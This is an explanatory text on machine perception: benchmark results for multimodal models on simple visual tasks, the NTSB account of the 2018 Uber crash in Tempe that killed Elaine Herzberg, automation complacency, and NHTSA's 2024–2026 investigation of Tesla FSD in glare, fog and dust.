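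Other sensors help more with some targets than with others. A laser scanner or radar can detect a person whatever is printed on their shirt, but radar cannot read a speed limit. A stored map could supply the limit if it is up to date.

### Attacks and accidents

Rain, dirt and faded paint alter images, but not in ways chosen to fool a network. In the linear example, a random change had a hundredth of the effect of a chosen one, so poor results under attack do not show how often a network will fail in normal traffic. A good driving record does not show that a system is secure either, because there may have been no attacker on those roads. Engineers can estimate the risk of accidents by testing in representative conditions, but when they assess attacks, they have to assume that someone will study the defence and adapt to it.

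Cars in a fleet often run the same software, so one altered sign could cause the same mistake in each one that passes. Most accidents do not repeat in this way. Still, someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction can simply remove the stop sign, which endangers human drivers too and requires no knowledge of neural networks. Infrared light is a different kind of threat because a driver or road crew looking at the sign would see nothing wrong.

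## Simple visual questions put to multimodal models

Multimodal models, which are large language models that also accept images, sometimes fail on unaltered pictures that most people find easy. They may miscount mugs on a table or lose track of a line where it crosses another. Gemini 1.5 matched people at naming rotated objects in 2024, but people do much more with a picture than name what is in it. Several tests from 2026 measure these other abilities. Their results differ widely, partly because the researchers chose questions and tested human participants in very different ways.

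### BabyVision and its rising scores

*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) contains 388 questions that need very little language or knowledge. They cover spotting fine differences, following lines, imagining objects in three dimensions and continuing visual patterns. In one puzzle, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the task is to match each item to its bin. About two thirds of the questions have no answer options, so guessing helps little.

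Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, while GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. The adults made no mistakes counting the blocks in a stack where some blocks hid others, but the best model got 20.5% of these questions right.

The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the 3-year-olds but was about 20 percentage points behind the 6-year-olds. The comparison with ages is rough, because that gap is only four questions and all the children came from one school.

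By November 2026, reported scores had passed 80%. NVIDIA's page for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, lists a developer-reported score of 85.7%. That is about eight points below the adults, compared with a gap of 44 points in January. The January and November results are not strictly comparable, because the January models received only an image and a question. Kimi K3 could also run Python programs, which might have let it enlarge or measure parts of a picture. The questions are public, too, so developers may have trained their models on similar puzzles.

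### Whether visual detail is lost in words

Chen and colleagues blame the failures on a "verbalization bottleneck". They argue that models turn a picture into something like language before reasoning about it, and lose whatever language cannot express, such as the exact curve of an edge. In the puzzle with the bins, Gemini 3 Pro wrote out a route for each line, switched lines at a crossing and matched two of the three items to the wrong bins. A person would follow the line with their eyes or a finger.

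A vision network converts the picture into tokens, which are lists of numbers rather than words, and the language model processes these together with the question. The model then writes its answer, often after lengthy written reasoning. Detail could be lost in the vision network, in the step that passes its output to the language model, or during the written reasoning. The proposed explanation mainly concerns the later stages.

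Chen and colleagues base it largely on the models' written reasoning, which is not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 1,400 similar puzzles, rewarding it for correct answers. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on following lines and paths fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. They suggest that training mainly improved written reasoning, which is of little use for following a line. But the fall amounts to about one question, and the model improved at finding identical shapes and unfolding cubes, which are also hard to describe in words.

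If words are the problem, models that draw their answers might do better. The researchers adapted 280 of the questions for image generators, which had to trace the path or circle the answer. The best generator got 18.3% right and failed every maze. This is only weak evidence that words are not the problem, because the generators are different models and may be worse at understanding pictures.

Visual detail can be lost before a model starts to write its answer. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of image tokens that one model received from 1,280 to 16, and its accuracy fell from 88% to 76%. In the same study, a language model that received the output of a standard vision network made different errors from a simpler system that used the same type of network to match pictures with captions. Errors may therefore depend on how a system uses the vision network's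 output as well as on what the network encodes, although the two systems also differed in size and training.

The evidence therefore shows that models lose visual detail, but it does not show that putting the detail into words is the main cause. A stronger test would be to train a simple classifier to follow a line using only the image tokens. If the classifier succeeded where the full model failed, the tokens must have contained the necessary detail, and the model must have lost it later.

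### Getting an easy question right every time

A model that can answer a question may still get it wrong on another attempt, or when a small detail changes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family has an original question and three variants that alter details such as names or layout but keep the task equally hard. The prompts include pictures in 79 families and are text only in the other 57. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

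Each model answered every prompt six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the score for a single try is c/6. The stricter score is the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct:

four out of four = c(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3) / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3)

If five of the six answers are correct, the single-try score is 5/6, or 83%. The stricter score is 120/360, or 33%, because all four answers drawn are correct only when the wrong one is among the two left over. If four of the six are correct, the scores are 67% and 7%.

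Multiplying the stricter scores of a family's four prompts gives the chance that all 16 answers are right. If three prompts are perfect and the fourth has five correct answers out of six, the family scores 33%. If all four have five out of six, it scores about 1%.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The table shows the top five and three others. The last column covers only the 51 families in the vision category, which includes counting, colours, charts and reading text in images.

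| Model | One try (%) | All 16 right (%) | All 16 right, vision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 62.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 | 4.1 |

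The top five models scored 96% to 98% on one try and averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. Some drop is inevitable, since a model with an independent 97.8% chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than that because its errors were concentrated in about a dozen prompts, which it usually got wrong on every attempt. It scored 97.9% when at least one of four answers had to be correct and 97.5% when all four did. Across all the models, consistent failures and inconsistent answers contributed about equally to the shortfall.

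Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. More than half of the counting errors were near misses, such as being off by one. An AI model assigned these causes, and people only spot-checked them, but a second model from another company attributed 72% of wrong answers to visual perception.

More reasoning improved vision scores only slightly. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score for getting all 16 answers right from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. This is consistent with the idea that written reasoning cannot recover lost visual detail, but it does not show where the detail was lost.

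Like image classifiers, the multimodal models tended to fail on the same prompts as one another. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, while the other three caused few errors.

### Human scores on Humanity's First Exam

Four people tried each seed using only pen and paper. They were right 90.8% of the time on the seeds in the final test, which is lower than the top models' single-try scores on all the prompts. Even that figure is inflated, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least three of the four people had solved it. On all 315 candidate seeds, people were right 80.3% of the time.

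People did not answer the variants or repeat any questions, so nobody knows how they would score when all 16 answers must be right. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance of getting each answer right, they would answer all four prompts correctly on a single try 68% of the time and get all 16 answers right 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better than this on repeated questions because they would remember their answers, but the study does not show that people are more consistent than the best models.

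The choice of questions also favoured people, because the researchers kept a seed or variant only if at least one model had failed on it during development. The scores therefore do not show how often models fail on everyday questions. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the questions were complete, so the researchers could not have selected questions for those models' failures, but the models may share weaknesses with older ones.

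People did best on vision and worst on mathematics and rule-following among the candidate seeds, while the models did the reverse on the final seeds. An average over all the questions can hide people's lead in vision because the models' lead in arithmetic offsets it.

### Human scores and viewing conditions

Kang and colleagues studied how much people's scores depend on the way they see the pictures. They took 96 questions from each of ten existing tests, for a total of 960, and gave each question two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Of the 153 people who took part, 100 took the main test online, and the table shows their results.

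| Condition | Time to view the image | Question first shown | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7 |
| Free viewing | No limit | After the image | 75.8 |
| Guided search | No limit | Before the image | 81.0 |

Of 20 models, 13 beat people who had just a glimpse, but only six beat people in guided search. So seven models did better or worse than people depending on how the researchers ran the human test. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, got 93.5% right and beat people in every condition.

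Even guided search does not show people at their best. One of the ten tests, V\*, requires finding small details in large photographs. Its creators reported human accuracy of 99%, but in guided search it was only 61%. Kang and colleagues showed the pictures at most 17 centimetres wide, with no way to zoom in, so some details may have been impossible to see. More than three quarters of the questions that strong models got right and most people got wrong came from V\* and two similar tests.

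The number of answer options also affects accuracy. In a separate experiment, 33 people answered 192 of the questions with their original two to five options. Their accuracy was 16 to 21 points lower than with two options, though guided search remained the best condition.

Most published tests leave out details of how people were tested. Kang and colleagues examined reports on 101 tests of this kind and found that 52 gave no human score. Another 28 or so gave a score without the number of people tested. Only one stated a time limit for its participants, and only one gave the screen resolution.

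The study also compared which questions people and models got wrong. The strongest models' errors overlapped most with those of people who could look for as long as they liked. The overlap was greater than accuracy alone would predict, but still modest. On a measure similar to error consistency, the closest match between a model and people was about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one person and the majority of the others in guided search. Telling models to answer like someone who had only glimpsed the picture changed many of their answers but did not make their errors resemble those of people who had.

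### What a fair human baseline requires

Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard condition, because models also receive the question with the image and have no fixed viewing time. People and models should answer the same questions, with the same options and scoring. When small details matter, people should be able to zoom in. Researchers should also report how large the images were, how long people could look at them and how many people answered each question.

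The other studies suggest further requirements for a fair comparison. If a model can run programs that enlarge or measure a picture, people should have comparable tools. If a model must be right 16 times in a row, people should face the same test, with enough time between attempts that they cannot repeat an answer from memory. Questions should also be chosen without regard to who gets them right, because selecting those that people pass and models fail guarantees a gap.

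The right viewing condition also depends on how a system will be used. A driver surprised by a hazard gets little more than a glimpse of it, while a doctor reading a scan can search it. A model that does worse than people in guided search might still recognise a hazard better than a driver who has just looked up, so neither comparison can replace the other.

### Abilities that remain weak

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 questions. It included only questions that three people had all answered correctly, and excluded those that were too easy for models. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 65.6% right, even though it needed only one correct answer in three attempts at each question.

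Counting was by far the weakest ability. No model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions, and the average was 16%. One picture contains 106 rings of a particular colour, and GPT-6 Astra's three answers were 56, 78 and 121. A person with ordinary eyesight could count them, though it might take patience. Models also had trouble reading text exactly as it appeared. In one cartoon the letters spelled "cirto", but all four models in the example answered "grito", Spanish for "shout", which suited the shape of the speech bubble.

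GPT-6 Astra solved 84% of a small set of line-tracing questions, although following lines had been one of the hardest tasks in BabyVision. The two tests use different questions and scoring, so comparing their results does not directly measure progress. But the results suggest that a model that works through language can learn to follow a line.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people and models can infer something that a picture or video does not show directly, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why someone stops running after a bus. Twenty people got 93.1% of the 522 questions right, while GPT-6 Astra got 53.6%. Its score fell to 6.6% without the pictures and videos, so it could not have relied mainly on clues in the wording. The models were usually weakest at understanding social situations, where GPT-6 Astra got 46.1% right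 and people 89.1%. The researchers traced 53% of the models' failures to errors in perception, such as missing a decisive detail, and most of the rest to wrong inferences about things out of sight.

The choice of questions again favoured people, because reviewers had to agree unanimously on every answer. Kimi K3, whose developer reported 85.7% on BabyVision with Python, scored 25.5% on this test. In Kang and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Luna beat people at guided search, but it scored 21.0% here. A high score on one set of simple visual questions is therefore a poor guide to performance on another.

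### Where these models fit into driving

Most vehicles do not use general multimodal models to detect other road users. They use smaller, faster networks that are trained on road scenes and have to process many frames per second. The models tested by Guo and colleagues generated an average of about 4,000 tokens of reasoning per question, which would take far too long to react to a pedestrian stepping into the road.

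Some developers use related models for other parts of driving, such as interpreting unusual scenes and helping to plan the vehicle's actions. They can also use the models to search and label recorded footage when training faster networks.

The weaknesses would have different effects in these roles. If a model miscounts pedestrians while labelling footage, its mistakes could enter a detector's training data, although a person would have time to check the labels. A model that helps to plan a manoeuvre has to judge what people are about to do. In Guo and colleagues' test, the most common cause of wrong predictions about what would happen next was misjudging which way someone or something was facing. Drivers rely on the same cue to tell whether a pedestrian is about to cross.

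## The 2018 death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, also failed to judge in time where a pedestrian was going. Its sensors detected Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, 5.6 seconds before the car hit and killed her, but its software did not predict that she would be in its path until the last 1.2 seconds. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car.

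The car was a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving system. An employee, whom Uber called the vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, examined the car's data. The main account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its *Vehicle Automation Report* gives more detail on the software.

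### The last 5.6 seconds

The car carried radar, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software combined their readings and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted where each object would go.

The table follows the log. The distances are calculated by multiplying the average speed between two entries by the time between them. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, for example, the car averaged 44.2 mph, or 19.8 metres per second, so it covered about 20 metres.

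| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Metres to impact | Metres covered before next entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | 110 | 8 |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | 102 | 20 |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | 82 | 6 |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | 76 | 2 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | 74 | 24 |
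| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 50 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | 48 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | 28 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | 22 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | 4 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | No change | No change | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

The 110-metre total is close to the NTSB's figure for the distance at first detection, 350 feet (107 metres). The car slowed slightly in the last 1.5 seconds, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel about 35 centimetres before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

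### Why detecting her was not enough

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions, called its tracking history, and from a goal that came with its label. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so it treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crossing had no goal either. The software could still predict that they would cross if it kept the pedestrian label long enough to measure their movement, but it never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian.

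Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history. Calculating a velocity from positions takes at least two of them:

velocity = (new position − old position) / time between them

After each change, the software had only one usable position and often predicted that the object would stay there.

The lane widths in the report suggest that Herzberg walked about 9 metres across the road in the 5.6 seconds, or roughly 1.6 metres per second. Between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact, the lidar could have measured about 1.6 metres of sideways movement. Extending that movement in a straight line for another 4.2 seconds would have put her nearly 7 metres further across, in the car's lane.

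Lost history does not fully explain the wrong prediction. The software labeled her a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, long enough to build up about a second of history, yet it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The goal attached to the label seems to have outweighed her actual movement, so keeping the history might not have been enough without changing the goals.

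At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software assumed the pedestrian was stationary and so planned to steer around her to the right. But she was walking from the car's left to its right, and three tenths of a second later that plan was no longer possible.

The car could have stopped in time without emergency braking. Uber limited its deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and its jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, to 5 metres per second cubed. The car therefore needed 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted deceleration. At about 44 mph, it needed roughly 42 metres to stop within these limits, so it had to start braking by about 2.2 seconds before impact. It had detected the pedestrian about 5.6 seconds before impact, which left 3.4 seconds in which to start.

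The car did not need the right label for the pedestrian, because a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object moving steadily towards its lane is also a reason to slow down. Better classification would probably have helped in Tempe, but a safe design also has to work when classification fails.

### Emergency braking

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, held back braking for one second. Uber called this delay action suppression. False alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason, so the delay gave the software time to check the hazard and find another path, or the operator time to take over. The operator got no alert when the delay began.

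After the pause, the car would brake if permitted braking could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, without braking hard to make the impact less severe. Removing only the pause would therefore have changed little in Tempe, except that the alarm would have sounded a second earlier.

By then, braking as hard as the software's limits allowed would not have helped much. Braking would have built up so slowly that the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, by a rough calculation. The car itself could brake much harder, at about 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity. At that rate it would have needed about 21 of the remaining 22 metres to stop. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so it might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

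The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, the Volvo system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but their results are supported by a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, in which a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

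### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the first lap of the test route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. About 6 seconds before the crash, she looked down again, and she looked up about a second before impact.

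An attentive driver would probably have seen Herzberg in time. The car left a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, with a clear view of her from 74 metres away. The NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start responding. Investigators who went to the site at night found that a person could see considerably more than the car's video showed, in which she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. In a police test, an officer driving at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothing with a bicycle from 194 metres. The test likely overstates how far away a driver would have noticed Herzberg, since the officer knew what to look for and was driving slowly.

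Uber had removed several protections against an inattentive operator. Its cars originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. In autumn 2017, the company gave both jobs to one person, after introducing a tablet that made recording easier. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the operator had driven the test route 73 times and spent 152 hours supervising cars in autonomous mode.

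Uber banned phone use and had cameras facing its operators, but it rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber also had no safety division or dedicated safety manager for its test programme. It trained operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators routinely encountered them, but the software did not include such crossings among pedestrians' possible goals.

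### What the NTSB named as the cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It said Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against operator complacency, all resulting from the company's safety culture. The other contributing factors it named were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

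The website Visual Expert criticises the NTSB for leaving the driving system out of the contributing factors. It argues that the software failed to identify Herzberg as a pedestrian for over four seconds and did not ask the operator to take over in time. The criticism is fair for the formal statement of causes, but the NTSB did address the software in its separate findings. It found that Uber did not adequately manage the system's inability to classify her and predict her path, and that Uber's braking rules and the disabling of Volvo's system increased the risk.

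An attentive operator or accurate path prediction would probably have prevented the crash, and Volvo's braking would probably have prevented it or made it much less severe. Any one of these could have made up for the failure of the other two. The operator's phone use mattered so much because Uber had left her as almost the only backup. Despite the other failures, only she was held legally responsible. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported.

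### How attention falls when automation works

Uber expected a human operator to make up for the car's weak perception. This assumes that someone can watch a system for hours while little goes wrong and still react within a second or two when it fails. The NTSB concluded from decades of research that people are very poor at this. Studies have found automation complacency, meaning too little attention to an automated system, in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial monitoring. People also miss more failures when failures are rare, so making automation more reliable can make the person supervising it less reliable.

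If a system makes one dangerous error every 100 hours and its supervisor misses 10% of them, one error goes uncorrected every 1,000 hours. If engineers make the errors ten times rarer but the supervisor now misses half of them, one goes uncorrected every 2,000 hours, so the combination is only twice as safe.

According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, while their skill at it declines. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) connects the shift from active driving to passive monitoring with lower vigilance and slower reactions, because the driver has too little to do. Even with ordinary driver assistance, people tend to watch the road less, according to research cited in *The Dynamics of Attention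 across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026).

Failures that give no warning are especially hard to catch. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) describes an experiment in which automatic lane-keeping stopped working without an alert. Drivers who were busy with something else responded more slowly and strayed out of their lane more often. The Tempe failure was similar, since the operator heard nothing while the software's labels were changing.

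The crash is weaker evidence of complacency than this research is. The operator put her phone in place before setting off and streamed a show for the whole trip, which looks more like deliberate rule-breaking than a gradual loss of attention. Many uneventful trips may have made streaming seem safe, but one case cannot show this. It also cannot show how many collisions Uber's operators had prevented.

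Cameras that watch the driver are one possible remedy, but they have not solved the problem in cars sold to the public. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in 2024 involving BlueCruise, a Ford system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. Both cars hit stationary vehicles, and three people died. Just before impact, one driver was looking at the car's display and the other at a phone, according to Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation*. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked, and the driver monitoring system failed to detect glances away from the road, according to CNN (2026). The second driver was also drunk, so overreliance on automation explains only part of that crash.

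### What changed afterwards

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. By then its software kept an object's tracking history when the object's label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian might cross anywhere. Uber had removed the one-second pause and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It had also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, which cut the time to reach a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared from 1.4 seconds to 0.35.

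Engineers changed the frequency of Uber's radars and set rules for which system had priority, so Volvo's automatic braking now stayed on. Each car again carried two people, and a new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. In the simulation, the system recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, correctly predicted her path and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. This is good evidence that the sensors had recorded enough information to avoid her. The new software differed in several ways, so the simulation does not show which change mattered most. The engineers also already knew about the crash. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the pause, but only at speeds up to 25 mph.

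In 2019, the NTSB noted that every production vehicle on public roads still needed a person to monitor it or take over, but companies such as Waymo now carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Those cars have no driver to brake when the software misreads something. The NTSB's warning about supervision still applies to systems like BlueCruise, which depend on the driver to notice what the car has missed.

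## Tesla's camera-based driving in glare, dust and fog

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and controls speed, but like BlueCruise it needs a driver to watch the road. In mid-2021 Tesla began removing radar from its cars, and FSD now relies on cameras alone to detect what is ahead. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that can order recalls, began investigating crashes in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust had obscured the road.

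### The Arizona crash and the investigation

The only known death in these crashes happened on Interstate 17 in Rimrock, Arizona, just after 5 pm on 27 November 2023 (NHTSA gives the date as the 28th). Two vehicles had collided and blocked the left lane. A Toyota 4Runner stopped and two people got out to help direct traffic, then a Tesla Model Y hit the 4Runner and one of the two people, according to KQED. Johna Story, 71, died at the scene. Carscoops reports that video from the Tesla shows low sun obscuring the road. Police brought no charge because the sun was also in the driver's eyes, and they said glare had contributed to the earlier collision as well (EnergyCapital). Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case ended in a settlement on undisclosed terms (TTNews, *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*).

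The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, PE24031. It covered four crashes and about 2.4 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The agency sent Tesla its first questions in November 2024 (*Information Request ID PE24031-01*).

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a step it must take before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026). According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, including the one that killed Story and another that injured someone. The agency was also examining six more recent incidents.

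By then NHTSA had narrowed its concern to FSD's degradation detection system, the software that should recognise when the cameras no longer have a good enough view and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

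NHTSA sent 24 more requests on 2 July 2026 in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked how far away FSD can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to warn the driver. It also asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Another request listed 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asked whether they implied more capability than the system has.

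The answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. The investigation appears to have still been open at the end of 2026. An AI-generated article by 试驾备忘录, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (5 December 2026), treats it as ongoing.

Nobody can compare the system's crash rate in glare, fog and dust with that of human drivers without knowing how far it has been driven in those conditions. Tesla executives quoted by EVWire said customers had driven nearly 10 billion miles with it by April 2026. Nine crashes are few for that distance, but most of those miles were presumably in good visibility. Tesla also told NHTSA that gaps in its data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, so there may have been more than nine.

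### What glare, fog, dust and darkness do to an image

Each pixel of a camera sensor collects electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it, up to a limit. Above that limit, it records the same maximum value however bright the light is. When the sun is low, the pixels around its image can all reach the limit, and the camera then records nothing that distinguishes an object in that part of the picture from the glare.

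Glare also reduces contrast in the rest of the picture, because light scattered inside the lens and by dirt on the windscreen adds a bright veil. Suppose the road has a brightness of 100 units and a pedestrian's coat has 50, so the coat is 50% darker than the road. If the veil adds 900 units to both, the road measures 1,000 and the coat 950, so the coat is only 5% darker.

Fog produces a similar veil, which thickens with distance:

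C = C₀ e^(−kd)

Here C₀ is the object's contrast from close up, d is its distance and k depends on the density of the fog. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. If visibility is 100 metres, k is about 0.03 per metre, and an object keeps 41% of its contrast at 30 metres and 22% at 50.

Like fog, airborne dust scatters light, and it also absorbs some. It is often patchier than fog, so a car can pass from clear air into a dense plume in about a second. Dust that settles on the glass in front of a camera remains in the camera's image after the car has left the plume.

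In darkness the main problem is noise. Light arrives as photons, at random moments, so if a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. With 10,000 photons this variation is 1% of the signal, and with 100 it is 10%. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs movement, since a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels almost a metre in a thirtieth of a second.

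NHTSA's investigation is mainly about conditions that a car cannot compensate for. The July letter says that headlights may deal with darkness, wipers with ordinary rain, and exposure adjustments with some bright lights.

### How eyes and cameras cope

Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest parts of a scene that an eye or camera can register at once. Estimates for the eye are often between 1,000 and 10,000 to one. A simple camera sensor that takes one exposure is near the bottom of that range. Many automotive sensors combine long and short exposures, and their makers advertise ratios of a million to one or more. The eye therefore has no clear advantage over a good automotive camera, although combining exposures can cause errors when something moves between them.

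Over time, the eye adapts to a much wider range of brightness, from starlight to midday sun. But the eye takes about half an hour to adapt fully to darkness, while a camera can change its exposure within a few frames, which gives the camera an advantage when a car enters a tunnel. However, each region of the retina adjusts its own sensitivity, whereas a simple camera uses one exposure for the whole picture.

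Drivers can also lower the visor, squint or lean to one side, and because their eyes are several centimetres apart, one eye can often see past a speck of dirt that blocks the other. A fixed camera can't move to see around the same speck. But a car has several cameras, which cover every direction at once, while a driver has to choose where to look.

### Tesla's account and its changes

Tesla introduced the degradation detection system when it began phasing out radar. It reported the Arizona crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after the crash, and began developing an update to the system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

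In April 2025 an analyst asked Musk how cameras would cope with sun glare, fog and dust. Musk replied that glare does not blind them because Tesla uses "direct photon count", according to the transcript in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*. Cameras normally process the sensor's readings into a picture that looks good to people. Tesla skips this step and gives its network the raw readings. Musk said the car could then drive almost straight at the sun, and that in fog it could see as well as a person can, or slightly better.

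This could help, because ordinary processing compresses the readings and can discard small differences in very bright or very dark areas. But it cannot recover anything from a pixel that has reached its limit, or undo the scattering of light by fog, which happens before the light reaches the camera. Musk gave no measurements, and NHTSA has asked Tesla for its test results and a list of the cars that use the method.

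Tesla has also changed its cameras, but accounts differ on which cars have the new ones. According to TTNews, executives said in April 2026 that the company had changed cameras on older vehicles. According to MarketBeat, Musk said that Tesla "did change the cameras some months ago" and that the NHTSA filings concerned older vehicles, which suggests that only newer cars have the new cameras. MarketBeat's account fits better with Musk's statement on the same call that cars with Hardware 3, Tesla's previous computer, would need a new computer and new cameras to match its successor. He said Tesla would have to set up small factories to do that work efficiently.

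### Recognising a degraded view

Tesla's degradation detection system is a runtime monitor, a component that checks a perception system during use and warns when its output may be unreliable. Unreliable output is hard to recognize because a blinded camera and an empty road can both result in no detected objects.

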